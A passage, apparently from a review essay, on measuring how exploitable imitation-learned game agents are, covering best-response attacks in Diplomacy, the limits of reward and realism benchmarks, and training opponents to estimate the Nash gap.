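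*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used a different kind of attack on an imitator of human play and on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker considers moves that a human might make, samples a few likely replies from the agent under attack, and chooses the move with the best average outcome according to a value network, which predicts who will do well from a given position. A value network trained on human games made wrong predictions for games against the human imitator, so the attacks were weak and would have made the imitator look harder to exploit than it was. The researchers therefore used a value network from a separate reinforcement learning run.

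Bakhtin and colleagues later made training fast enough to attack a search agent directly instead of a clone of it, at least in a two-player version of Diplomacy. They compared an opponent trained from scratch, which treated the agent as a black box, with one that started from the agent's own policy and value networks and learned to exploit it. Using both methods on an expert and its imitator would show how much more exploitable the imitator is.

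### Benchmarks that measure reward or realism

According to Freihaut and colleagues, earlier work on multi-agent imitation, such as Song and colleagues' adversarial method from 2018, is mostly empirical and isn't designed to learn a Nash equilibrium. A benchmark that reports only the reward imitators earn together, or against fixed opponents, doesn't put an upper limit on the Nash gap. For example, the rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock would pass both tests if the fixed opponents were experts.

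Realism scores have the same limitation. Suppose a driving simulator scores imitators on how closely their speeds, distances and collision rates match those of recorded drivers. If nobody in the recordings forces their way into a queue, an imitator that always gives way could score very well. But a driver who pushed in among these imitators could save time at every junction, whereas real drivers might have closed the gap.

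A benchmark could check for this by training an opponent for each role after the imitators are trained. Plotting the opponent's score against its training time, as in the SearchBot paper, would show whether it was still improving when training stopped. If it was, the measured gap is probably too low. A flat curve is better evidence that the gap is accurate, but it isn't conclusive, because the opponent may have stopped improving before finding the strongest strategy.

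The experiments by Freihaut, Viano, Bergerault and their colleagues use small constructed games, grids and two solved board games, with experts whose policies a program can calculate. None tests imitators of human drivers, poker or Go players, or language-model agents trained on recorded play. The Diplomacy tests come closest to imitation of real players, but people playing Diplomacy aren't necessarily in equilibrium, so a large Nash gap could partly result from faithfully copying human weaknesses.
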